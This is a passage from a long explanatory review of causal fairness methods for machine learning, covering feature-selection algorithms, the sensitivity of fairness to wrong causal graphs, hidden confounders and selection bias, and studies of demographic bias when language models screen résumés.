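Features kept in phase two need a different argument, because the application channel does depend on sex. An ideal classifier gives the true probability of the target for every combination of inputs, so its predictions would not depend on a feature that adds no information about the target. Sex then could not influence the prediction through the application channel.

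### Testing features in groups

SeqSel tests candidates one at a time, and in phase one it may have to try every combination of admissible variables. With three admissible variables, that is up to eight tests per candidate.

A faster version, GrpSel, tests many candidates together. If a set is independent of the protected attributes, GrpSel keeps every member after one test. Otherwise it randomly splits the set in half and tests each half, repeating this until it has isolated the candidates that fail. With one test per set and 64 candidates, one of which fails, GrpSel needs 13 tests (one for the full set and two at each of six splits), while SeqSel needs 64. If all 64 fail, GrpSel needs 127, so the saving depends on most candidates passing.

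Running fewer tests also produces fewer false alarms. On synthetic data with 1,000 records, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 5 of 500 candidate features and about 47 of 1,000. GrpSel wrongly dropped none with up to 900 candidates and fewer than 5 with 1,000.

These errors only reduce accuracy. The opposite error, keeping an unfair feature, is more serious. Testing hundreds of features at once on 1,000 records could make it more likely, because one weak proxy is easy to miss in a large set. A test that finds no relationship does not prove that none exists. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) similarly warns that low rejection rates in its own simulations do not establish independence.

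### What the experiments found

Galhotra and colleagues measured fairness by conditional mutual information, the amount that an outcome still reveals about the protected attribute once the admissible variables are known. Zero is enough for interventional fairness. The table compares the real outcomes with the predictions of a model trained on GrpSel's features. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending, which they used to predict hospital visits:

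| Dataset (protected attribute) | Admissible variables | Real outcomes | Predictions | SeqSel tests | GrpSel tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS (race) | Arthritis diagnosis | 0.015 | 0 | 343 | 247 |
| MEPS (race) | Arthritis diagnosis, mental health | 0.014 | 0 | 420 | 390 |
| German Credit (age) | Account status | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS (race) | Prior convictions, age, severity of charge | 0.01 | 0 | 257 | 83 |
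| Adult (sex) | Hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 | 23 |

The information fell in every case, but it was small to begin with, and a model that gave everyone the same answer would also score zero, so the accuracy results are just as important. Models that used every feature were the most accurate but had the largest gaps in error rates. Using only the admissible variables kept the gaps small but made the models much less accurate. The models built on the features SeqSel and GrpSel chose had small gaps and lost little accuracy. Another method, which removed the features that best predicted the protected attribute, missed some of the unfair ones.

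COMPAS was more difficult. Galhotra and colleagues report that its admissible information is correlated with race, which affected the fairness of the trained model. Conditional mutual information doesn't detect this problem, because it ignores any difference that the admissible variables explain. Causal fairness doesn't generally imply equal treatment of groups by statistical measures, although Galhotra and colleagues say it does. If savings is admissible, a lender that approves everyone with savings and refuses everyone else has a conditional mutual information of zero, yet it turns away far more of the good borrowers in group B than in group A.

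The researchers also changed how strongly the protected attribute influenced the target in the test data. Models built on their selected features kept a zero gap in error rates, while the gap for methods that alter the training data rose by up to 15%. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found much less stability when the overall frequency of the outcome changed. It tested three standard statistical filters and dropping the protected attribute, so it doesn't contradict the results for SeqSel, but it suggests that feature selection is not inherently robust.

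### Two harmless features can reveal group together

Suppose a data broker sells the lender two columns of zeros and ones. The first records a fair coin flip for each applicant. The second repeats the flip for members of group A and reverses it for members of group B, an operation called exclusive-or. Each column is 1 for half of each group, so neither alone helps predict an applicant's group, but together they determine it because they match for group A and differ for group B.

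SeqSel would keep both columns. GrpSel would detect the problem when it tested the pair, but it would then split the pair, and each column would pass when tested alone.

Galhotra and colleagues exclude this case by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph. The case violates faithfulness because group has an arrow to the second column, and the two are independent only because the coin is exactly fair. Their proof that combining two fair sets of features always gives a fair set also relies on this assumption.

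An exactly fair coin is unlikely, but a nearly fair one is enough to cause trouble. If the coin comes up 1 on 51% of flips, the second column is 1 for 51% of group A and 49% of group B. A test with the usual 1% threshold would need about 17,000 applicants, split equally between the groups, to have a 50% chance of detecting this difference, and the German Credit dataset has only 1,000. A lender can reduce the risk by testing whether the features on its final list together predict group among people with the same savings.

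### No trained model is ideal

The guarantee for phase two is fragile because it depends on an ideal classifier. In the researchers' own results, several features admitted in phase two had non-zero importance, so the trained models were using them. The paper acknowledges that features kept in phase one stay fair with a less than ideal model, but those kept in phase two may not.

Postcode failed in the example above because the target was the officers' decisions, which had favoured Hillside. If the lender uses repayment as the target instead, postcode passes phase two, because it adds no information about repayment once savings are known. An ideal classifier would give it no weight. But if Dockside's savers happened to repay slightly less often in the lender's records, an ordinary model could learn that chance difference and give everyone who lives there a lower score.

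The lender could avoid this by skipping phase two. If the features add no information about the target, omitting them shouldn't make an ideal model less accurate. If accuracy drops without them, the model was relying on them, and the guarantee no longer applies to it.

### Fair features that the tests miss

The tests can also reject features that interventional fairness allows. In the credit-score version of the loan example, savings = 10 − 4G + U, where G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and U is thrift, which is unrelated to group. Suppose thrifty people also stay with the same bank longer, regardless of how much they have saved.

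Years with the bank is now related to group overall, because group B has lower savings on average. It is also related to group among people with equal savings. With savings of 8, an applicant from group A has a thrift of −2 and one from group B has a thrift of 2, so the group B applicant has probably been with her bank longer. Years with the bank therefore fails phase one whether or not savings are held fixed.

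But if someone set every applicant's savings to 8, neither savings nor years would depend on group any longer. Interventional fairness permits the feature, but to find this out the lender would need data from an intervention, such as a programme that gave people savings at random. In one synthetic dataset of 1,000 variables, the algorithms missed one feature for this reason.

### When a permitted feature completes the pair

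Now suppose the lender can buy a perfect measure of thrift. It passes phase one because it is unrelated to group. But the lender also knows each applicant's savings, and (10 + thrift − savings) / 4 equals G. A model trained on the officers' old scores could therefore infer everyone's group and reproduce the full nine-point gap, although neither group nor postcode is an input.

Faithfulness doesn't exclude this case, because thrift is independent of group in the causal graph. The model also satisfies interventional fairness, because if someone set everyone's savings to the same value, the subtraction would no longer reveal group and the predictions would not depend on group. But the lender will use the model on people whose savings haven't been set this way, so the subtraction can still reveal their group.

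This example is modeled on one in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), in which an employer subtracts an aptitude score from a coding score and is left with the applicant's gender. They argue that the coding score's admissibility doesn't excuse the resulting disparity, because the coding score alone doesn't account for it. Their reasoning seems right for the lender too. The lender could detect the problem by measuring the conditional mutual information of the finished model's predictions, which would be well above zero.

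Dutta and colleagues want to measure how much disparity the admissible features leave unexplained, which they call non-exempt disparity. Their measure is

min Uni((Z, U_a) : (Ŷ, U_b) | X_c)

where Z is the protected attribute, Ŷ is the prediction and X_c is the admissible features. Uni is "unique information", meaning what the prediction's side of the formula reveals about the other side that X_c does not. The minimum is over every way of dividing the background factors, such as ability or thrift, into U_a and U_b.

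The background factors are included to detect disparities that cancel out on average. Suppose an advertiser shows a software job to men with high coding skills and to women with low ones. If half of each sex has high skills, men and women are equally likely to see the advertisement, so one can't infer a person's sex from whether they see it. Yet skilled women don't see it while equally skilled men do, a disparity that appears only when one considers skill and the advertiser's decision together.

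The measure satisfies their six requirements. For example, it is zero if the model is counterfactually fair, and it never rises when a feature becomes admissible. Computing it requires the true causal model, including the background factors. They prove that no measure based on the data alone can meet all six requirements. Their proof uses two imaginary employers who each record gender, a test result and a hiring decision. At the first, the test result mixes ability with gender, and the decision removes gender again. At the second, the test result is pure ability, and the decision mixes gender in. If gender and ability are both fair coin flips and the mixing is by exclusive-or, the two employers' records look identical.

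SeqSel also works from data alone, so it can't distinguish these employers either. Dutta and colleagues offer simpler measures for practical use, each with a known weakness. The unique information in the prediction alone never flags a counterfactually fair model as unfair, but it misses the unfairness in the job advertisement example. Conditional mutual information detects that unfairness if coding skill is admissible, but it can also flag a fair model as unfair.

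Their approach can limit how much a model uses a feature, whereas SeqSel must either keep the feature or drop it. For example, an employer could rely heavily on a coding test and penalise any disparity from reference letters during training, so that the model uses the letters only to the extent that they add none.

### Selecting without an admissible list

Ling and colleagues object that nobody has a clear criterion for choosing admissible variables, and that the same feature can pass or fail depending on the choice. Their algorithm, FairCFS, uses Markov blankets instead of admissible variables. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the blanket is known, no other variable gives further information about the variable it surrounds.

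FairCFS finds the Markov blankets of the target and the protected attribute. It considers only features in the target's blanket, so it never adds the irrelevant features that SeqSel can admit in phase two. It keeps a feature that is only in the target's blanket if the feature is independent of the protected attribute given that attribute's blanket. It keeps a feature that is in both blankets if the feature is independent of the protected attribute given some subset of the other variables in that attribute's blanket.

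The test for features outside the blanket adds little, because by definition everything outside a variable's blanket is independent of it given the blanket. In the example with the officers' decisions, the blanket of group contains savings and postcode. FairCFS drops both and keeps years with the bank, although group influences years through savings. In effect, it treats savings as admissible when testing years but excludes savings from the features the lender may use. The algorithm replaces the user's judgment with a rule about which variables are next to each other in the graph, and that rule is hard to defend as a principle of fairness.

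The researchers compared FairCFS with SeqSel on seven datasets. These are some of the results for logistic regression, with the gap in rates of favourable predictions between groups:

| Dataset | Accuracy, SeqSel | Accuracy, FairCFS | Gap, SeqSel | Gap, FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 69.8% | 69.8% | 7.2 points | 1.2 points |
| COMPAS | 63.0% | 57.2% | 10.4 points | 3.5 points |
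| Credit card clients | 77.9% | 77.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Students, mathematics | 82.1% | 91.9% | 9.5 points | 13.6 points |

The zero gaps for credit card clients are weak evidence for FairCFS. About 77.9% of those clients did not default, so a model that predicted "no default" for everyone would have the same accuracy and no gap. With a different type of model, which bases each prediction on the outcomes of the most similar people, FairCFS was only 36.8% accurate on the same data. The mathematics dataset has just 395 students, and Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are unreliable on samples that small.

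### Features that arrive one at a time

A bank may keep creating new features to detect fraud, such as a customer's largest payment in the past ten seconds or the past day. *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SFCF, a method for this situation. SFCF maintains one Markov blanket for the target and another for the protected attribute, and updates both as each feature arrives.

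SFCF's strictest version removes every feature related to the protected attribute, even indirectly. Two other versions restore features that had seemed redundant, to recover some accuracy. Suppose the target, repayment, depends only on savings, and years with the bank is related to repayment only through savings. SFCF removes savings because it is related to the protected attribute. Years with the bank is then no longer redundant, so the most permissive version restores it to the model, where it substitutes for savings. The intermediate version avoids this by restoring only features unrelated to the protected attribute.

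On five datasets, the intermediate version reduced the average gap in error rates from 0.22 with all features to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 79% to 75%. An older method that keeps every feature and gives training examples different weights reduced the gap nearly as much, to 0.11, with 77% accuracy. SFCF's clearest advantages are its speed, at a few seconds per dataset, and its shorter feature lists. On one dataset, however, the strictest version kept only one of 12 features, and accuracy fell from 68% to 55%.

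### Where newer work stands

Some recent researchers repair the data instead of dropping columns. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) estimate what the records would look like if protected attributes affected the outcome only through admissible variables, then edit the records to match. They criticise earlier repairs that enforce only independence. In their example about hiring manual workers, such a repair can produce data in which every woman is weak and every man is strong. Their method preserves more of the original relationships and doesn't require a causal graph, but it still assumes faithfulness and needs a list of admissible variables.

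*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* evaluates a list of features as a whole, by measuring how much group membership would still reveal about the outcome once the features are known. This avoids the weakness of testing features separately. But in the loan example, the measure is zero both for savings alone and for savings with postcode, so it gives the lender no reason to leave postcode out.

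*Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, notes that SeqSel doesn't need a complete causal graph, but concludes that the field still relies too heavily on causal knowledge that practitioners lack.

### What the user must supply

The features selected can depend almost entirely on which variables are listed as admissible. If the lender in the example with the officers' decisions stops treating savings as admissible, then with the same data and tests, savings, years and postcode all fail both phases. SeqSel keeps only the application channel, which predicts nothing.

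Galhotra and colleagues' choices are open to dispute. They treat age as protected in their German Credit experiment but as admissible in COMPAS and Adult. In Adult, where sex is protected, they also treat occupation and working hours as admissible. Someone who thinks discrimination pushes women into lower-paid occupations could reject that choice and get a different list of features from the same data.

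Users can't identify the protected attributes from the data either. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025) advises protecting attributes that a decision should not take into account, even if they are correlated with the outcome. The user also chooses the target, and that choice determined whether postcode passed phase two. The lender needs to know the group and sex of its past applicants to run the tests, although the finished model uses neither.

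## What happens when the causal graph is wrong or unknown?

SeqSel doesn't need anyone to draw a causal graph, but fairness definitions that permit some causal paths and forbid others depend on the graph's arrows. An expert can draw the arrows from knowledge of the subject, or software can infer them from data. Either may get them wrong, and a lender often can't detect the mistake from its own records.

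### Two graphs that fit the same data

In the loan example, savings and postcode could be linked in two ways. People with more savings may be able to afford higher-scoring places, or living in a higher-scoring place may help people save. Each account has its own equations, where G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B (the figures are invented):

| | Savings affect address | Address affects savings |
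|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 − 4G + noise | 5 − 2G + postcode score + noise |
| Postcode score | 2.5 − G + 0.25 × savings + noise | 5 − 2G + noise |

The noise terms are normally distributed and independent of group and of each other. If their variances are 16 and 3 in the first graph and 12 and 4 in the second, the two graphs produce identical data. Group A averages 10 for savings and 5 for postcode score, group B averages 6 and 3, and the correlation between the two features is 0.5 within each group.

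Suppose the lender has decided that postcode is a proxy that must not affect its decisions, even indirectly, and it wants to use savings alone. In the first graph, moving to a different postcode wouldn't change an applicant's savings, so savings is an acceptable input. In the second, each extra point of postcode score adds a point to her savings, and half of the four-point gap in savings comes through postcode. The lender would then have to remove postcode's effect from savings or stop using savings. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which graph is right, but the dates on which people moved and saved might.

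An arrow next to the protected attribute can matter even more, as Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, show. If the attribute A influences another variable C, the total effect of A on a favourable outcome y is

P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

If C influences A instead, and also influences the outcome, the effect is

Σ [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] × P(c)

where the sum runs over every value c. Suppose groups A and B are religions, and the lender decides by postcode alone, approving 92% of group A and 28% of group B. If religion influences where people live, its total effect on approval is 64 points. If where people live influences their religion, the effect is zero, because the lender treats both groups alike within each place.

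### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause, or unmeasured confounder, is an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones. Parents' wealth could raise both an applicant's savings and her postcode score, even if neither affects the other. If parents' wealth produced the whole correlation of 0.5 within each group, this third graph would also fit the data.

A lender that permits the route through savings and believes the first graph adds one point back to group B's postcode scores, to undo the part of group's effect that doesn't pass through savings. If parents' wealth is the real explanation, that part is two points, so one point remains in the postcode score. This becomes two points of forbidden influence in the credit score, where postcode counts double. A lender that permitted no routes would avoid this mistake, because group lowers the postcode score by two points in total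 in all three graphs.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, calculate how unfair a predictor that looks counterfactually fair could really be. They first fit a graph without hidden causes and train a predictor on its noise terms. Then they refit the equations on the assumption that the noise terms are correlated, up to a limit they call the confounding budget. The new equations give each person's features in the other group, and the researchers run these through the original predictor. Unfairness is the average squared change in the prediction:

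(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ′)²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for person i as she is, ŷᵢ′ is the prediction for her counterfactual self, and n is the number of people. With three or more features, the method searches for the pattern of correlations that produces the most unfairness. An analyst can also choose an unacceptable level of unfairness, find the weakest correlation that produces it, and ask experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

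On the law school data, unfairness jumped as the correlation rose from 0 to about 0.1, increased slowly up to about 0.9, and then climbed again. The researchers suspect that the first jump came from slightly wrong equations and the last from numerical instability. The pattern was similar in a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, which was used to predict health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation. At every level of confounding, the predictor was less unfair than a model using all the features or all except race.

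That is encouraging, but the comparison isn't like for like, because Kilbertus and colleagues measure the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's, rather than by how much those predictions change with race. The hidden causes they consider can link grades to test scores but can't link either to race, which excludes some of the most damaging cases.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

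If hidden causes could explain anything from none to all of the correlation between savings and postcode, the forbidden effect on the postcode score is between one and two points. The lender can report that range instead of choosing a single number.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a general method for calculating such ranges when hidden causes may link the protected attribute to the outcome, the mediators, or other background facts. The user sets a sensitivity parameter for how strong these causes may be, where 1 means there are none. The method finds the smallest and largest effects along each route that fit both the data and the parameter. It can also train a neural network to keep the worst-case effects within a chosen limit.

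These are average ranges from five runs on invented data with a hidden cause, where zero is fair:

| Model | Direct effect | Effect through the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Trained for fairness, ignoring hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Trained for fairness in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The researchers also predicted prison sentences for US drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so the result can't confirm that the method removed the right amount of the disparity.

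A range contains the true effect only if the sensitivity parameter is high enough. The user has to set this parameter from knowledge of the subject or a rule of thumb, and a lender that sets it too low will get a narrow range that misses the true effect.

### Who is in the data?

A lender's file covers people who applied, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that depend on group. Suppose thrift is equally common in both groups, but group B members are less likely to apply, especially if they aren't thrifty (the figures are invented):

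| | Thrifty people who apply | Other people who apply | Thrifty share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 57% |
| Group B | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 75% |

Among applicants, thrift is now related to group. Application is a collider here because both group and thrift influence it. Looking at only one value of a collider can create a link between its causes, and *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) warns that this biases estimates of causal effects.

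Suppose savings are 10 − 4G, plus 4 for thrifty people and minus 4 for everyone else, where G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Being in group B then lowers savings by 4 points, but among applicants the gap is 2.6, with an average of 10.6 for group A and 8 for group B. A lender that corrects for group by adding 2.6 points to each group B applicant's savings adds 1.4 too few. The group B members who applied were mostly thrifty, and the correction wrongly treats them as typical of their group.

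Police stop records can mislead in the same way. If officers stop members of one group on weaker grounds, the people they stop from that group will tend to have behaved less suspiciously than the other people they stop. Group and behaviour would then be related in the records even if they were unrelated in the population.

### What selection does to counterfactual fairness

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that selection undermines most counterfactual methods. These methods usually assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute and that everyone's background factors are independent of it. Together, the assumptions imply

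X(a) ⊥ A for every value a

where A is the attribute and X(a) is the features a person would have if her attribute were a. This condition, ignorability, normally holds in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment.

In the law school example, ignorability means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have been just like the women who did apply. But in the 1950s, many of those men would probably never have gone to college if they had been born female. The assumption can also lead the model to underrate people. Someone who applies despite a disability that halves her working hours is probably exceptional, but the model would treat her as an average applicant without the disability.

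The researchers accept that ignorability holds for sex at birth in the whole population, because sex is close to random. They prove that a model of the usual kind can produce the right counterfactuals only if ignorability also holds among the people in the data. It would hold in a full census or a random sample, but in other data it would generally hold only by an exact coincidence.

They also found a test that can rule such models out. In the Adult data on US incomes, men were about 2.1 times as likely as women to be included. If the usual kind of model were right, each woman would have been about 2.1 times as likely to be included had she been born male. But the dataset includes everyone in the census records who worked and earned more than $100 a year, so a woman who met those conditions was already certain to be included, and her probability could not have been higher. So no such model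 gives the right counterfactuals for sex in Adult, one of the most widely used datasets in this field.

For the law school data, the same test would rule these models out if, for at least one combination of grades and test scores, more than 75.3% of women had applied. The paper doesn't show that this happened. A model that passed the test could still be wrong.

If the causal model is wrong, a predictor built to be counterfactually fair guarantees only demographic parity among the people in the data. Path-specific methods also lose their guarantee, including in the experiments on the Adult dataset by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa.

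A defender might limit the counterfactual to the moment of application, when the selection has already happened. Fawkes and colleagues reply that someone's earlier grades should then stay as they are, so the analyst should change only the recorded sex. This comparison is much like the narrow reading of the but-for test, which can't detect proxies. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal argument because a child's race is related to her family's circumstances from birth, so ignorability is doubtful even in the whole population.

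### Do discovery algorithms agree?

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two are independent once others are held fixed. It then works out the directions of as many remaining links as the pattern allows. FCI does the same but allows for hidden common causes. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

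Even with unlimited data, these methods can't choose between graphs that imply the same independencies. Binkytė and colleagues ran all three algorithms on 100,000 records generated from an invented graph with seven arrows. Each algorithm found the right links but could determine the direction of only four.

On the COMPAS data, PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and a fourth method did not. Estimates of the total effect of race ranged from 5 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the graph. Several graphs also contained undirected links, so the researchers tried both directions. The table shows some of the results, where a positive number is a disadvantage for non-white defendants or women:

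| Effect | Algorithm | Arrow from race or sex to age | Arrow from age to race or sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race on reoffending, through age and sex | PC | 9.6 points | −6.4 points |
| Sex on income, through age and marital status | PC and FCI | 18.4 points | −0.3 points |
| Sex on income, in total | GES | 19.6 points | 15.7 points |

Reversing the arrow between age and race turned indirect discrimination against non-white defendants into discrimination in their favour. But neither age nor race causes the other. The two are probably related in these records partly because of who ends up in them, in which case neither arrow is right. An analyst who knew this could reject both graphs, but would then need a method that accounts for how people are selected into the records.

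Zanna and colleagues ran PC, FCI and GES on the Adult data to look for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary. PC found a direct path from sex and several indirect paths through variables such as working hours. GES also found a direct path from sex but none from race. FCI left most of these links unresolved, and its only fully directed path to salary started from marital status. No path from a protected attribute appeared in all three graphs.

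These results also conflict with those of Binkytė's team, whose PC and GES graphs had no direct arrow from sex to income in the same dataset. The two teams used different columns, and Binkytė's team ruled out arrows that ran backwards in time. An auditor could therefore reach a different verdict by changing such choices, even with the same algorithm.

Combining causal discovery with expert knowledge may be more reliable, according to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares learned graphs with one that experts drew for heart failure patients. The value of this comparison depends on how accurate the experts' graph is.

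### Working with part of a graph

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) start from a graph in which the direction of some links is unknown. They sort features into those that the protected attribute influences in every graph consistent with what is known, those it influences in none, and those it influences in only some. Their strict method uses only the features that the attribute never influences, while a relaxed method also includes those it influences in only some of the graphs.

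In simulations with ten variables, unfairness was zero for the strict method, 0.023 for the relaxed method, and 0.200 for a model that only left out the protected attribute. Their typical errors were 1.137, 1.031 and 0.637, so the fairer methods were much less accurate. The researchers derived the partial graphs from the true ones, so these figures don't reflect any mistakes an algorithm would make in learning a graph from data.

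If nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute, they prove that no doubtful features remain. That assumption is reasonable for sex at birth. In data on 395 students, they concluded that sex influenced study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Dropping those features raised the error in predicting grades only from 3.48 to 3.51.

The assumption helps less with the loan example. It shows that group influences both savings and postcode, so the strict method drops both and leaves the lender nothing to use. A lender that permits only some routes needs to know whether savings affect postcode or the reverse, which the assumption doesn't show. The method also assumes no hidden common causes or selection bias.

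### A model that needs no graph from the user

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) built FairPFN, a neural network that makes fair predictions without requiring the user to supply a causal graph. They trained it on data from about 1.5 million invented causal models. Each model produced records in which a protected attribute influenced the outcome, and a second version of the outcome with the attribute's arrows removed from the graph. The network learned to predict this second version from the original records. Given a real dataset, it predicts what outcomes would be without the attribute's influence.

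This is more plausible than it may sound, because FairPFN removes the attribute's total effect. The total effect of group is the same in all three graphs for savings and postcode, so removing it doesn't require knowing which graph is correct.

The user still has to say which column is the protected attribute. FairPFN assumes that this attribute has only two values, that no hidden cause links it to the outcome, and that real data resemble the invented models. The designers' choice of models therefore replaces the user's graph, and an applicant would find it harder to challenge 1.5 million invented models than one missing arrow. Because FairPFN removes the protected attribute's total effect, a lender can't specify that savings are a permitted route.

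### Putting the assumptions in writing

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make it easier to challenge a causal graph that may be wrong. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that a lender commit to a published graph, with its forbidden routes marked, before using a model. A signed record would tie each decision to that version of the graph, so the lender couldn't change its account of the permitted routes after a complaint.

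One audit measures harm as the share of applicants whose decision would change if a change in their group could affect it only through forbidden causal paths. In one test on invented applicants, gender directly affected approval, and the measure was 0.430 with the correct graph. Leaving out the arrow from gender to approval lowered it to 0.012, below the audit's limit of 0.05, so the audit missed the discrimination. Adding an incorrect arrow to the correct graph raised the measure only slightly, to 0.445.

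A lender that draws its own graph therefore has a reason to leave arrows out. Publishing the graph helps only if someone outside the company can spot the missing arrows. Experts may also disagree. The two who advised on the graph scored 0.81 for agreement on which arrows exist and 0.74 for agreement on which are permitted, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a form called a Causal Card to any claim that a system is fair or unfair. Its six fields cover the decision and the claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds under other plausible graphs, how well supported the claim is, and what the institution did in response. In their example for the Adult data, they rate the evidence "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and advise against any firm claim based on a single algorithm's graph.

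The researchers haven't tested the cards with auditors or lenders. They also offer no general rule for which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include, so a lender could list only the graphs that suit it.

If the lender wants to decide by savings alone, an honest card would include the graph in which address affects savings. It would say that whether postcode influences savings is unresolved, and that dated records of moves and bank balances could help settle the question. The lender would still have to decide whether to use savings in the meantime. Zanna and colleagues don't think the lender must wait for certainty, but they argue that a risk of serious discrimination can justify extra precaution.

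## What counts as an input when a model reads a whole résumé?

The methods described so far assume that each fact about a person has its own column, which a builder can keep, adjust or delete. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, can screen job applications by taking in a job description and a whole résumé and outputting a score or a yes or no. An employer can't exclude sex by deleting a column, because the résumé isn't divided into columns. "Captain of the women's rugby team" is evidence of both leadership and sex, so deleting the line removes both.

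Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California let job applicants go ahead with a class action against Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use. The applicants allege that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and age.

### Removing the name

Employers who want anonymous applications usually start by deleting names. Gao and colleagues measured how much difference a name makes, though they didn't test deleting it. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The model decided whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

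GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose white-named candidates 2.1 percentage points more often. The other 13 models, all released later, either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Deleting names would therefore help different groups depending on the model, and would change little with some models. The apparent reversal since 2023 is less certain, because the test included only one model that old.

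Deleting the name from a résumé can also change its score, whatever group the name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. One model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, for both men's and women's names and for names suggesting a Black, Hispanic or white person. Another scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with none. An employer that removes names from only some applications could therefore create a score gap unrelated to the candidates' group.

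### What the rest of the text reveals

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested résumés without names. They wrote one for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by keeping the qualifications the same and adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women.

Models could infer both ethnicity and sex almost perfectly from these additions. In a closer test of one model, languages alone revealed ethnicity but were almost useless for inferring sex. Activities, volunteering and hobbies each made sex easier to infer. Human readers did about as well as the models once they saw everything.

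The additions also affected decisions by the 18 models tested. When a model compared each version with the original résumé, the gap in win rates between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Versions associated with Chinese men usually did best, and those associated with Indian candidates usually did worst. Some hobbies might reveal useful skills, but when résumés differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested.

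An employer could respond by deleting the languages. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether models could still infer a candidate's background, using 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Every résumé listed English as the only language, and only the prose about community work and interests differed. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but individual models ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were subtle.

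Yet this information hardly affected the scores. Any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. When the models had to choose between two candidates, minority résumés appeared to win only 39% as often as Anglo ones, but most models called nearly every pair a tie once they were allowed to. Chen and Xiao attribute the forced-choice gap to the test itself, partly because the models tended to pick whichever résumé came first. But an employer with one interview slot can't accept a tie, so a tie-breaking preference could still matter.

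The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues included languages, the strongest clue to ethnicity, and their scoring test counted how often each group got the top score for a job. A one-point difference barely changes an average but can keep someone off a shortlist. Chen and Xiao tried the same count, but their estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Group membership can even enter a résumé through the software that writes it. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. After they deleted the names and neutralised gendered word endings, a simple classifier based only on word use still correctly identified whether the name had been a man's or a woman's for 83% of ChatGPT's résumés and 88% of Gemini's,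 compared with 50% by chance. It was little better than chance at identifying whether the name had been German or Turkish.

The main clue to an applicant's gender was the word for a specialist. The models tended to use the gender-neutral *Fachkraft* in women's résumés, while ChatGPT preferred a form of *Fachmann* in men's. The choice of word didn't reflect a difference between the applicants, because the underlying profiles were identical. The researchers suggest that applicants can avoid the problem by leaving their names out when they ask a chatbot for help. They didn't test whether the difference in wording affects hiring.

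### Turning the résumé back into variables

Swapping names or hobbies on a résumé shows whether a model responds to a cue, but it can't show how much of a gap between groups comes from real differences in qualifications. Measuring that requires résumés in which sex, education and experience are related as they are in the population. *PopResume* provides 60,884 such résumés, all artificial, for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

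The researchers started with US census survey records of workers aged 18 to 44, which included sex, race, age, state and education. They used a long-running household survey to predict each person's years of experience. They took first names from birth-year records for each sex and surnames from census figures for each race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with invented schools, employers and job duties. The text never states sex or race.

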